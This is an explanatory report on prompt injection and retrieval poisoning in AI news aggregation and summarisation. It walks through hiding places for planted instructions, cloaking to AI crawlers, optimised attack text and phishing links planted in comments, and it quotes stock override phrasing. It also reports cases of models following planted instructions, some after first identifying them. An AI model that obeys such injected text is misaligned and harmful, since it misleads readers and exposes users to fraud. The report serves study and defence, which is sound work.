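# Injection and manipulation risks in automated news aggregation and summarisation

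## How does text from the open web become an AI news summary?

In automated news aggregation, software collects, sorts and republishes news. For most of its history, this software showed a headline and a link, and readers went to the publisher for the rest. Since 2023, search engines, chatbots and news apps have increasingly put a written summary before the link. A large language model (LLM), which is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, writes the summary. A news pipeline is the whole process of collecting articles, selecting some of them, and having an LLM summarise them or use them to answer questions.

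Much of the text in these pipelines comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, including spammers. If the software picks up a spammer's page, the summary may present its claims in the same even tone as a newspaper's. Anyone who wants to change what people read about a company, a candidate or a war therefore has a reason to publish pages for these pipelines to pick up. Following one article through a pipeline is the easiest way to see where it can be manipulated.

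### One article, from crawl to citation

Suppose the Eastmere Courier, an invented local paper, reports at seven in the morning that the council will close the harbour bridge on 3 March for eleven weeks of repairs.

The article enters the pipeline through a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads the pages it finds, or through a feed, a machine-readable list of new articles that the publisher maintains. At this point the Courier controls the text, together with anyone it lets write on the page, such as commenters and advertisers. The checks at this stage concern access more than content. A site can list the crawlers it does not want in a small public file, but this helps only if the site knows their names and their operators comply. When Columbia Journalism Review tested eight chatbots for *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines*, the companies behind only five had published their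 crawlers' names, and chatbots still retrieved material from publishers that had blocked them.

By noon, an aggregator (a site, app or feed that republishes or lists articles from many other sources) has copied the story word for word. A content farm (a site or network that produces many cheap articles to gain search traffic, advertising money or influence) has rewritten it and changed the closure date to May. All three versions, including the Courier's original, go into the index, the search engine's stored copy of the web. The search company controls the index, and its software looks for duplicates and spam, but nobody checks the story with the council. If the Courier corrects its article at two o'clock, the index keeps the old wording until the crawler next visits.

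When a reader asks Google about the news, its system sometimes runs several related searches and merges the results, as the company explained in a reply reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. Google also decides whether to write a summary at all. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview, Google's generated summary, for 13.7% of them. Searches worded as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. For politics the rate was 7.5%. Google also turns the feature off for some searches about breaking news and shows a row of original articles instead, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). This restriction has limits, since Xu and colleagues saw the overall rate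 rise to 32.1% on the day of the Artemis II launch.

The next step, retrieval, selects a few texts from a large store or a search engine for the LLM to read. Ranking software scores pages on how well they match the search and on signs of reputation, such as links from other sites. Publishers have tried to influence these scores for as long as search engines have existed. Changing pages or links to raise a page's ranking is called search engine optimisation (SEO), and it becomes spam when it breaks the search engine's rules. Ranking is the most serious check in the whole chain, but it tests relevance and reputation, so a false article on a well-regarded site can pass.

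AI summaries also draw on sources beyond the top search results. Xu and colleagues found that, on average, 29.8% of the sites an AI Overview cited were missing from the first page of results for the same search. Of all the cited sites, 56.2% appeared exactly once in the 40 days, so small and obscure sites do get in. The sources missing from the first page scored slightly higher for credibility than the others, averaging 0.757 against 0.724 on a scale from 0 to 1 built from expert and crowd ratings. However, about 40% of the references had no score, and a newly made site would normally be among those.

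The pipeline next reduces each chosen page to plain text, removing the design and usually the menus and adverts. A person looking at the Courier's page can see that a remark is in the comments section or that a box is an advert, but the extracted text may run both together with the article. It can also include text that the page hides from readers. Although the operator wrote the extraction software, the words still come from whoever put them on the page.

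Software then assembles the prompt, the complete text that the LLM will read. The prompt normally contains the company's standing instructions, the reader's question and the extracted passages, here from the Courier's article, the aggregator's copy and the content farm's version. Markers may show where each passage starts, but the model receives it all as one continuous text, written by the company, the reader and three websites.

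The LLM writes its summary from this text. It may give the right date, mention that sources disagree, or give May instead. The company controls the model and its instructions, but no person chooses the sentences and no editor sees them before the reader does, so any check at this point is automatic.

Last, the system attaches citations. The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had a median of eight per summary. Readers can use a citation to check a claim, but its presence isn't evidence that anyone has done so, and few readers will. The Reuters Institute found that across 27 countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the news source, which is a little under half of those users.

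### The kinds of system and who uses them

An AI search summary, such as an AI Overview, is text that a search engine generates and shows above its links. Readers get it without asking, and Google's users cannot opt out. A chatbot with web search, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, does something similar in a conversation the user chose to start. Both draw on nearly the whole open web, so a page published by anyone has at least a chance of reaching the prompt.

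News apps tend to be more closed. Many summarise only articles from publishers that the operator has approved, and the bullet points that a newspaper prints above its own story draw on that story alone. An outsider has to become an approved publisher or get text onto an approved publisher's page to reach such a system. A home-made feed digest is a script, often a few dozen lines long, that fetches feeds chosen by its owner each morning and has an LLM condense them. Choosing the feeds keeps most strangers out, but there is often no ranking or spam filter, and everything on the feeds goes straight into the prompt. If one of the feeds is a forum or a keyword alert, anybody can add text to it.

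The best audience figures are for chatbots. In the *Digital News Report* (2026) from the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute, based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, the share who use AI chatbots for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. It was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% called AI their main source of news. The growth came largely from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe; use was not rising in the UK and the US, as Press Gazette pointed out. The figure was higher in a survey by the British regulator Ofcom, which covered a longer period. Of 5,397 adults, 21% had used AI for news in the past month, according to Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*.

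Far more people come across AI summaries without looking for them than seek them out. Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) reports on a separate Reuters Institute survey in nine countries, in which 57% had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine in the past week and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of a news story. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical answers, gives a figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for Google's AI Overviews alone. Neither the 57% nor the 2.5 billion is specific to news. Many of those summaries will have been about topics such as recipes or football, and Google limits its summaries on politics. The audience for AI news summaries probably lies somewhere between the tenth of people who seek them out and the majority who see AI answers on any subject.

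Many people who use these tools trust them. In the *Digital News Report*, 44% of chatbot users said they trust news from chatbots, against 17% of non-users. In the survey that Simon describes, 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers. Of those who use chatbots for news, 33% ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable, so a manipulated answer could also mislead them about which sources to trust.

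### Two routes for an outside attacker

A ferry company that wanted to profit from the Eastmere closure could publish a page about the bridge that includes a sentence telling the AI system, rather than human readers, to recommend the company's boats. This is indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an LLM will read so that it follows them instead of the user's or developer's. It can work because the prompt is one run of text, and the model has to infer which parts are instructions and which are material to summarise.

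The company could instead publish an article falsely stating that engineers expect the bridge to stay shut for two years. If the article ranks well enough for the system to retrieve it, the LLM reports the claim as it would one from any other source. This is retrieval poisoning, which means publishing text designed to be retrieved and to change the answer through its claims rather than through instructions. A filter that looks for hidden commands would not flag the article, because it contains none.

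In both cases the attacker controls a good deal at the start of the pipeline and little after that. The attacker writes the text and chooses the site's name, the number of pages and when to publish. The attacker's server can also send crawlers a different version of a page from the one people see, which is called cloaking. The attacker can buy links and more sites, and can post on other people's pages through comment sections. But the attacker cannot choose how readers word their questions, whether a summary appears, how the ranking works or what the company's instructions say. The attacker also cannot take down the Courier's article, which may be in the same prompt and contradict the false one. An attack is more likely to succeed when no such article exists. The attacker can also test the attack by asking the public system likely questions and adjusting the page until the answer changes.

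### How often summaries go wrong with no attacker

In June 2025 a Radio France journalist asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini presented lines from a Radio France comedy segment as fact and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of them. There had been no attack, but someone who saw only the answer might well have suspected a planted source. A wrong answer alone is therefore poor evidence of manipulation. An investigator needs to trace the error to a particular page, or run the same question with and without that page.

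*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, reports one of the largest tests of how AI assistants handle news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a problem of any size in 81%. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

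Some of these errors would look like tampering to anyone expecting it. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC issued with the study lists invented links and syndicated articles credited to the wrong publisher. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

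The 45% figure is an imperfect guide to ordinary use today. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most people would not do and which may have produced extra sourcing failures. The products have also changed since the study, and they were already improving then. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% in the BBC's first study to 37%. In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on a July 2026 event, still gave the October 2025 figures.

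Newer tests by other groups give very different results, mainly because they measure different things. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting. Each question was about a single detail, with the right answer among the options. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*. The chatbots did worse in Hindi, and their accuracy dropped sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 open questions about the news and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections.

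The most reliable baseline for search summaries comes from Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis. They split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 single claims and had an LLM compare each claim with the text of the pages that the Overview cited. Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. Overall, 11.0% of claims lacked support. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the matter; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim; and for 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted with each other. The true rate is probably lower, partly because the researchers could not collect text from social media and video sites. If those sites supported every claim that they might have supported, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also inflated the rate, because the cited pages had changed by the time the crawler fetched them. Among claims about politics,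 6.4% were unsupported.

The check measured whether the sources supported the summaries, not whether the sources were accurate, so an Overview that faithfully repeated the false ferry article would have scored perfectly. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the sources was largely unrelated to the faithfulness of the summary.

NPR reports that Google responded to the 1-in-9 finding by saying that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages. That explains little of the gap, since the researchers compared each claim with all the pages an Overview cited. Pages that the system retrieved without citing might explain more of it, but outsiders cannot see them.

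## How can a page give instructions to the model that summarises it?

The ferry company's planted sentence might work because the model receives the operator's request and the fetched pages as one text. This weakness comes from how an LLM produces its output.

### One text, several writers

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting a likely next token from all the tokens before it. A developer's instruction changes the output because the model has been trained to follow instructions. An instruction in the middle of an article can change the output in the same way.

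In a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and badly written software runs it. Programmers solved the problem by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database never runs the contents. An LLM has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as they can prevent SQL injection.

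Developers can at least label which part of a prompt is the task and which is outside text. *BASIS* (2026), a paper on defending models against injected instructions, gives several versions of a prompt for a simple summariser. The simplest puts the task and the outside text in the same message. A more careful version moves the task into the system message, which developers use for standing instructions. Another also wraps the outside text in a pair of tags and tells the model to summarise only what is between them. These labels make an attack harder, but the model still processes them as tokens, like the rest of the prompt.

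Injected instructions are hard to filter out of news because news is full of commands meant for people. An article may contain a notice telling residents to boil their water or a minister's order to evacuate. A good summary should include these, so an operator can't just delete every sentence that gives an order.

### The first demonstrations

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually the person typing to the chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that a third party could also inject prompts remotely, which they called indirect prompt injection. Their main real-world target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's Edge browser. They put their instructions in the code of web pages stored on their own computers, so none of the text went onto the public web.

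In one demonstration, the researchers planted an instruction for Bing Chat to use nothing from the *New York Times*. When they asked for the US headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary. When they asked about the newspaper, the chatbot replied that the *Times* had lost its credibility, and cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge. Another instruction led the chatbot to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The researchers also got it to summarise search results wrongly and to include unlabelled advertising. In a mock e-mail program, one message made the model forward that same message to people in the user's address book.

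Greshake and colleagues reported examples but no success rates, though they wrote that their instructions often worked on the first try. Because they opened a local file, they also skipped the hardest part of a real attack, getting a search engine to pick the page. Their work showed that the attack was possible on a commercial product in 2023, but not how often it would succeed on a current one.

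### Where an instruction can sit

A web page contains much more text than a reader sees. The table lists the main places where an instruction can appear and the conditions under which it reaches the model.

| Place | Can a reader see it? | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Article text and readers' comments | Yes | Whenever the extractor treats it as part of the main text |
| Text hidden by styling, such as transparent or off-screen text | No | When the software removes the styling but keeps the words |
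| Image descriptions and labels for screen readers | Not normally | When the extractor keeps them, or the model receives the full page code |
| Metadata, such as the page's description of itself | Sometimes, in a link preview | When the pipeline reads the metadata or a preview made from it, or passes on the full page code |
| Structured data, a machine-readable summary for search engines | No | When the pipeline reads it separately or passes on the full page code |
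| Comments that programmers leave in the code | No | When the model receives the full page code |
| Response headers, technical lines that a server sends with a page | No | When the pipeline passes on the server's whole response |
| Titles and summaries in a feed | Yes, in a feed reader | When the pipeline copies feed entries into the prompt |

Which text on a page reaches the model depends largely on the extractor, the software that turns the page into text. According to *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark for extractors, most production systems use ones that follow fixed rules, because these are fast and reliable. One of them, Mozilla's Readability, scores each part of a page by how dense its text is. This is a reasonable way to find an article, but it doesn't test whether a person can see the words, so a hidden paragraph between two visible ones may look like part of the story.

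*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, describes a typical cleaning process. Its tool deletes menus, footers, sidebars, scripts and styling, then removes links and images, and then discards fragments of fewer than ten words. Those steps would remove an instruction in an image description or in structured data, which pages usually store inside a script. *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (2025) describes a process that also deletes comments in the code. Neither description mentions a check for hidden text. Deleting the styling can even make matters worse, because it removes the rule that hid a sentence but leaves the sentence.

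Extractors also differ in what text they keep. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared three of them on 2,000 pages from Iocaine, a program that traps unwanted crawlers in endless junk. One extractor, Trafilatura, found no main text in 1,999 of the pages, while the other two kept the text of the links. A planted sentence could therefore reach one company's model but not another's.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how often models followed instructions planted in several of these places. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, let a retrieval system choose passages from them, and had open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters answer questions. The standard prompt told the models not to follow instructions in the retrieved text, but they still followed the planted instruction for 34.0% of questions when it was in hidden text, 30.1% when it was off-screen and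 27.8% when it was in an image description. The rate was 23.2% for instructions written with invisible characters and 9.6% for those in screen-reader labels. On 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and forums, it was 22.7%. Guo and Wei chose hiding places that often survive processing, so a pipeline with a stricter extractor should be less vulnerable.

Some pipelines skip extraction and give the model the full code of the page. This exposes the model to instructions hidden in more places, but it may also help the model recognise them. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang collected about 15,000 planted instructions from live sites for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) and found just over half in response headers, where ordinary text extraction would never pick them up. In their summarisation tests, models followed planted instructions more often when given plain text than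 when given the code. They suggest that the code contains signs that a sentence is hidden, while in plain text the sentence looks like part of the article.

Newsletters have the same weakness as web pages, since most are also written in HTML. Forcepoint's *HTML payload hijacks email summarizer* describes two e-mails that would look almost identical to the recipient but produced different summaries. In 2024, Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, had already reported a newsletter with a joking instruction to praise it and a software company's home page whose structured data included a request for a warm recommendation.

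A site can use cloaking to show the instruction only to an AI company's crawler. Tenable (2025), a security firm, found that ChatGPT's crawler identified itself in its requests. The firm's test site sent the planted instruction only to visitors that identified themselves this way, and sent everyone else a harmless page. An editor who opened the cited link to check it would have seen the harmless page.

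### Verma and Yadav's test of eight hiding places

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, tested hidden instructions on a summariser. They made about 280 simple web pages, including blogs, news articles, reviews and product listings. Half were clean, and the other half were copies with one hidden instruction each. They put each instruction in one of eight places, chosen at random: a block set not to display, a transparent block, a code comment, a hidden script, an encoded attribute, a screen-reader label, a metadata tag or an image description.

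The researchers put the pages on a public hosting service and loaded them in an automated browser. They then gave the full code and the visible text of each page to two open models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B IT, and asked for a one-paragraph summary. They read the summaries to judge whether the instruction had worked. In one case, an instruction in a metadata tag made the model summarise a page of customer reviews in the voice of a pirate.

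Llama followed the instruction on 41 of 140 altered pages (29.3%) and Gemma on 22 (15.7%). Llama's failures came from metadata tags (17), code comments (12), transparent blocks (10) and hidden scripts (2). Gemma's came from transparent blocks (9), comments (7) and metadata (6). Neither model followed instructions hidden in the other four places.

That result seems to conflict with Guo and Wei's, in which hidden text and image descriptions were among the most effective places to put instructions. The input may explain part of the difference. Verma and Yadav gave the models the full code, in which a switched-off block is clearly marked as switched off. They also supplied the page's visible text, which may have included the transparent blocks, because a browser's usual command for extracting visible text leaves out switched-off blocks but keeps transparent ones. This doesn't explain why instructions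 in metadata and comments succeeded, since those appear only in the code.

The paper also used two automatic measures of similarity between each altered page's summary and the clean page's summary. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma. The other measure turns each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. It averaged 0.698 for Llama and 0.695 for Gemma.

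These scores are weak evidence about the attack. Gemma obeyed about half as often as Llama, yet its summaries changed in meaning by almost the same amount. Models often word a summary differently on a second attempt, and the researchers didn't compare two summaries of the same clean page to measure normal variation. The hand counts are better evidence, although they come from a small sample. Llama's true rate on such pages could be anywhere from about 22% to 37%, by the usual formula for sampling error. If the pages were split evenly among the hiding places, each had only 17 or 18.

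The experiment also differs from a news service in several ways. At least some of the pages contained meaningless business jargon, the models summarised one page at a time, and the pages didn't pass through a search engine or extractor first. The effect of an instruction to talk like a pirate is easy to spot in the output, whereas someone trying to influence the news would want a change that readers don't notice.

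### What an instruction could do to a news digest

An attacker's simplest goal is to remove a story. If a digest puts several articles in one prompt, an instruction on one page could tell the model to leave out a rival's article, much as Greshake and colleagues did with the *New York Times*. Processing articles separately limits the damage. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) describes such a system for journalists, which follows Google Alerts feeds, downloads each article, and has an OpenAI model summarise it and rate its usefulness from 1 to 5. A planted instruction there might raise its own article's rating but couldn't change another article's summary.

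An attacker could also add a claim, as in the Einstein demonstration, or try to get the page cited. Khodayari and colleagues found one site with 541 copies of a text that called the page the authoritative source on its subject and demanded that AI systems cite it. Such a citation would look the same to a reader as one the page had earned.

Injected instructions that send the reader to another site may be the most directly harmful. Tenable's researchers planted an instruction in a blog's comment section and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. The answer urged the user to click a link to a phishing site, according to SecurityWeek. The blog's owner doesn't have to be involved, and Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT* lists news sites with comment sections among the places where an attacker could plant such an instruction.

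In a news digest, a malicious page usually shares the prompt with clean ones, which gives the digest some natural protection. Wang, Jia and Gong (2025), in *ObliInjection*, tested how much this helps. They took 100 news events with six articles each, put an instruction in one article per event, and asked seven open models for a summary. The attack succeeded if the model called the news fake. A simple handwritten instruction worked 22.2% of the time on average, ranging from 0% on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to 87.5% on Qwen3 4B. Handwritten attacks tend to lose their effect when clean articles come after them, and an outside attacker can't choose the order.

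The researchers then had a program improve the text around the instruction. It started with invented articles about the same event, shuffled them together with the attack text, and calculated how likely the model was to give the attacker's answer. In simplified form, it looked for the text *x* with the lowest value of

L(x) = E[−log P(attacker's answer | request, shuffled articles including x)],

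where E is the average over different selections and orders of the invented articles. Over 200 rounds, the program replaced individual tokens and kept the versions with the lowest scores. The finished text worked 98.7% of the time on average, and at least 93.8% on every model. It didn't have to fit the event closely either. After tuning on ten events, it worked 97.6% of the time on the other 90.

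Those numbers apply to an attacker who has a copy of the model, because the program needs access to the model's internal values. Outsiders don't have that access for GPT or Gemini. When Wang and colleagues tuned a text on five open models and tried it on GPT-4o, it worked 24.0% of the time, but they don't say whether that figure comes from the news articles. They also put the text straight into the prompt, so they didn't test whether it would rank in a search or still be there after the page's text was extracted. They counted any answer containing the word "fake" as a success, so their results show that one article in six can take over a summary, but not that it can quietly change a detail.

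There is less research on working feed digests. In February 2026 the security company Snyk published audits of several add-ons that let AI agents prepare a daily news briefing. The audit of *ai-news-briefing* (2026) found that the add-on copied titles and snippets from public feeds word for word into the prompt. The audit of *ai-daily-digest* (2026) described an add-on that read 90 public blogs and had the agent score and summarise the articles. The audit of *ai-news-digest* (2026) warned that outside text could affect both the ranking and the summaries. These audits identify a weakness but don't measure how often an attack would succeed, and nobody seems to have published a 2026 test of an attack on a working news app or feed digest.

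### How copies carry an instruction further

Suppose someone hides a sentence in the Eastmere Courier's bridge article before the aggregator copies the article at noon. A digest that reads only the aggregator's feed will then receive the sentence without visiting the Courier's site. If the Courier finds and deletes the sentence an hour later, the aggregator's copy may still contain it. A digest that accepts only approved publishers has the same problem if the aggregator is on its list.

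Where an instruction is placed affects whether it is copied along with the article. An instruction in a response header is not copied, because the aggregator's server sends its own headers. If the aggregator copies the article's code, a sentence hidden in the body is copied too. If it copies only the words, the sentence becomes visible text. A reader might then notice it, but the styling that would have shown it was hidden is gone. Metadata can be copied into link previews, the small cards that social networks and messaging apps create from a page's description of itself. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions in this kind of metadata and point out that the instructions could reach other systems through the previews.

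A summary can also carry an instruction. Tenable's *HackedGPT* explains that ChatGPT used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's stored information, which in principle protected the user even if a page misled SearchGPT. But the researchers planted an instruction on a page that made SearchGPT end its answer with another instruction, and ChatGPT followed it without having seen the page. An aggregator that publishes AI summaries could pass an instruction to the next system in the same way, although nobody seems to have documented this happening with news.

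Respectable publishers can also pass on instructions without knowing it. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack Buried in a Bank Tokenized Deposits Report*, Turrin describes finding a prompt injection in an industry report by the company RWA.io. The company was as surprised as Turrin, who suggests it came in through a marketing agency hired to format and polish the report.

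## How common are planted instructions on the web, and do they work?

Turrin found the instruction in the industry report by chance. To learn how common such text is, researchers have to search a large sample of the web. The most detailed search so far is probably the one by Khodayari and colleagues, who used Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of billions of web pages every month.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

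The researchers processed about half of the October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion page addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is the server name in a web address, so a small site normally has one and a large platform may have many. Running an AI detector over all that text would have taken too much computing power, so they searched for phrases typical of planted instructions. They collected known wordings, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or take on a new role, from research papers and security reports, then swapped in synonyms to produce a list of 3,963 phrases.

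The search produced 27,860 matches on 999 hosts. Many were harmless, because tutorials, code samples and news stories about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches into groups, opened pages in a browser when the meaning was unclear, and kept only text that served as an instruction to an AI system. They automatically counted matches in response headers, where such phrases have no ordinary reason to appear. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

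By this count, about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 contained a planted instruction. Search engines don't choose pages at random, but if the eight pages that a typical AI Overview cites were a random sample of the crawl, roughly one Overview in 15,500 would cite such a page. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains, and a concentration among those ranked between 100,000th and 1,000,000th. News summaries that rely on well-known publishers should therefore be exposed to planted instructions less often than average, and those that draw on obscure sites more often.

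Most of the instructions were permanent features of their sites. Among archived copies of the same pages, 93% of those from three months earlier already contained an instruction, as did 66% of those from a year earlier. By contrast, someone trying to influence coverage of an election or a strike would probably put pages up for a few days or weeks.

The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, to find a wider range of examples. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The additional examples can't be used to estimate how common the practice is, because the researchers retrieved only matching pages from these services, but they do add to the evidence on what the instructions are for.

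### Who plants them, and why

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions on their own sites. Another 17.6% came from people supplying material to a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8%, or 220 instructions, were in comments and other user posts, but these appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts.

Just 54 templates account for 95% of the texts. The most common, which tells the model to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, which tells the model to repeat a fixed piece of text forever, appears on 1,018 hosts. Almost the same number of hosts, 1,017, sent a response header called X-LLM. The match suggests that one line in that header, perhaps the work of one operator or the default setting of some software, accounts for half of all the hosts in the study.

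Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions by purpose, sometimes giving one instruction several labels:

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
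| Improve the reputation of a person, product or page | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive, but much of it looks like self-defence. The study covered only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 must have carried both disruptive and protective instructions. One example tells the model to return random numbers, followed by a notice that any company training on the site gives up its own intellectual property. Instructions meant to expose AI visitors are usually milder, asking an AI system to include a certain word in its reply so that employers or forum moderators can spot automated applications and posts.

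A defensive instruction could still damage a news summary. If a publisher told AI systems to produce nonsense and a summariser obeyed, the reader would get nonsense. If the summariser refused to use the page, the summary would omit the article and rely on the remaining sources.

The 1,521 instructions about reputation are the closest to news manipulation. They include 1,040 that promote a product or some content, 542 that demand to be cited and 502 that demand a positive review. The 542 citation demands come from only two hosts, and all but one are copies of the text described earlier, in which a site called its pages the authoritative source on their subjects, so the number of hosts is a better guide to how many people are doing this. One instruction, written as an editor's note, addressed news pipelines directly. It asked AI content aggregators to give priority in all relevant feeds to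 something the researchers redacted. It may well have been a joke, because the writer had just told AI readers to take a break.

### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these instructions work. They chose 100 different instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise a page containing each one. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each model received every page in four forms, making 5,200 runs in total, and the researchers read all the answers. In the table below, a snapshot is a structured record of what a browser displays, and a raw response is everything the server sends, including the headers.

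| Form of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the instruction in 8.0% of their plain-text runs. The other groups of models followed it in 2.4% to 3.4% of theirs.

Plain text is riskier because it no longer shows which sentences were hidden. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections, which gave the price of a subscription as £52, and planted six instructions for AI assistants in it. Text extraction removed the two in a code comment and an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, including one asking it to tell the user that the subscription was free. A model reading the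 page's code could have seen that three of these four were hidden (one in white type, one in a block set not to display and one in a single-pixel element), but in the extracted text all four looked like the rest of the page.

The low figures for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading because they count runs with no usable summary as runs in which the instruction failed. The code of a page is much longer than its text, and some pages exceeded the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Excluding these runs raises the rate from 1.1% to about 1.4% for HTML and from 0.2% to about 0.3% for raw responses. Even this correction is probably too small, because these failures were most common among small models, which are also the most likely to obey. An operator who switched from plain text to HTML might therefore gain less protection than the table suggests,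 and would need a model that can handle the longer input.

The plain-text figure of 3.9%, by contrast, probably understates how often the models obeyed instructions that reached them. Stripping a page also removes response headers and code comments, where many of the instructions were, so the models may never have received some of the 100 in that form.

The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for the small models. In six runs, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

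These rates are far below those in the laboratory tests described earlier, in which Guo and Wei's models followed planted instructions for 22.7% of questions on real pages, and Verma and Yadav's followed them on 15.7% and 29.3% of altered pages. The models and tasks differed, and so did the quality of the attacks. Researchers choose wording and hiding places that they expect to work. Most people who plant instructions on the web seem to paste in a blunt command to drop the current task, which is the best-known form of the attack and the one developers are most likely to have prepared for. The 3.9% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often today's planted instructions work on a simple summariser, but a careful attacker could succeed more often.

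### Other searches of the web

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a scan of several monthly versions of Common Crawl. The scan also began with a search for known phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to classify each match as related to the page's subject or out of place, and people checked the results. Google found pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, promotion of businesses, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. One site contained text meant to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Another had instructions for AI systems to add certain context when summarising it. Google considered these instructions helpful but pointed out that the same method could add misinformation.

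Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no counts, so the number of additional cases is unknown. The malicious categories it described were data theft and destruction, with promotion listed separately, so the increase is weak evidence about attempts to slant a summary. Google judged the attacks unsophisticated and found few signs of the stronger methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Some promotional instructions were more elaborate, including one that an automated SEO tool seemed to have written.

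*Fooling AI Agents* (2026) collects cases from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The most elaborate was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. It contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that checks advertisements to approve the page. The attackers hid the text in many ways and labelled the methods in the page's code. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an advertising checker in real use.

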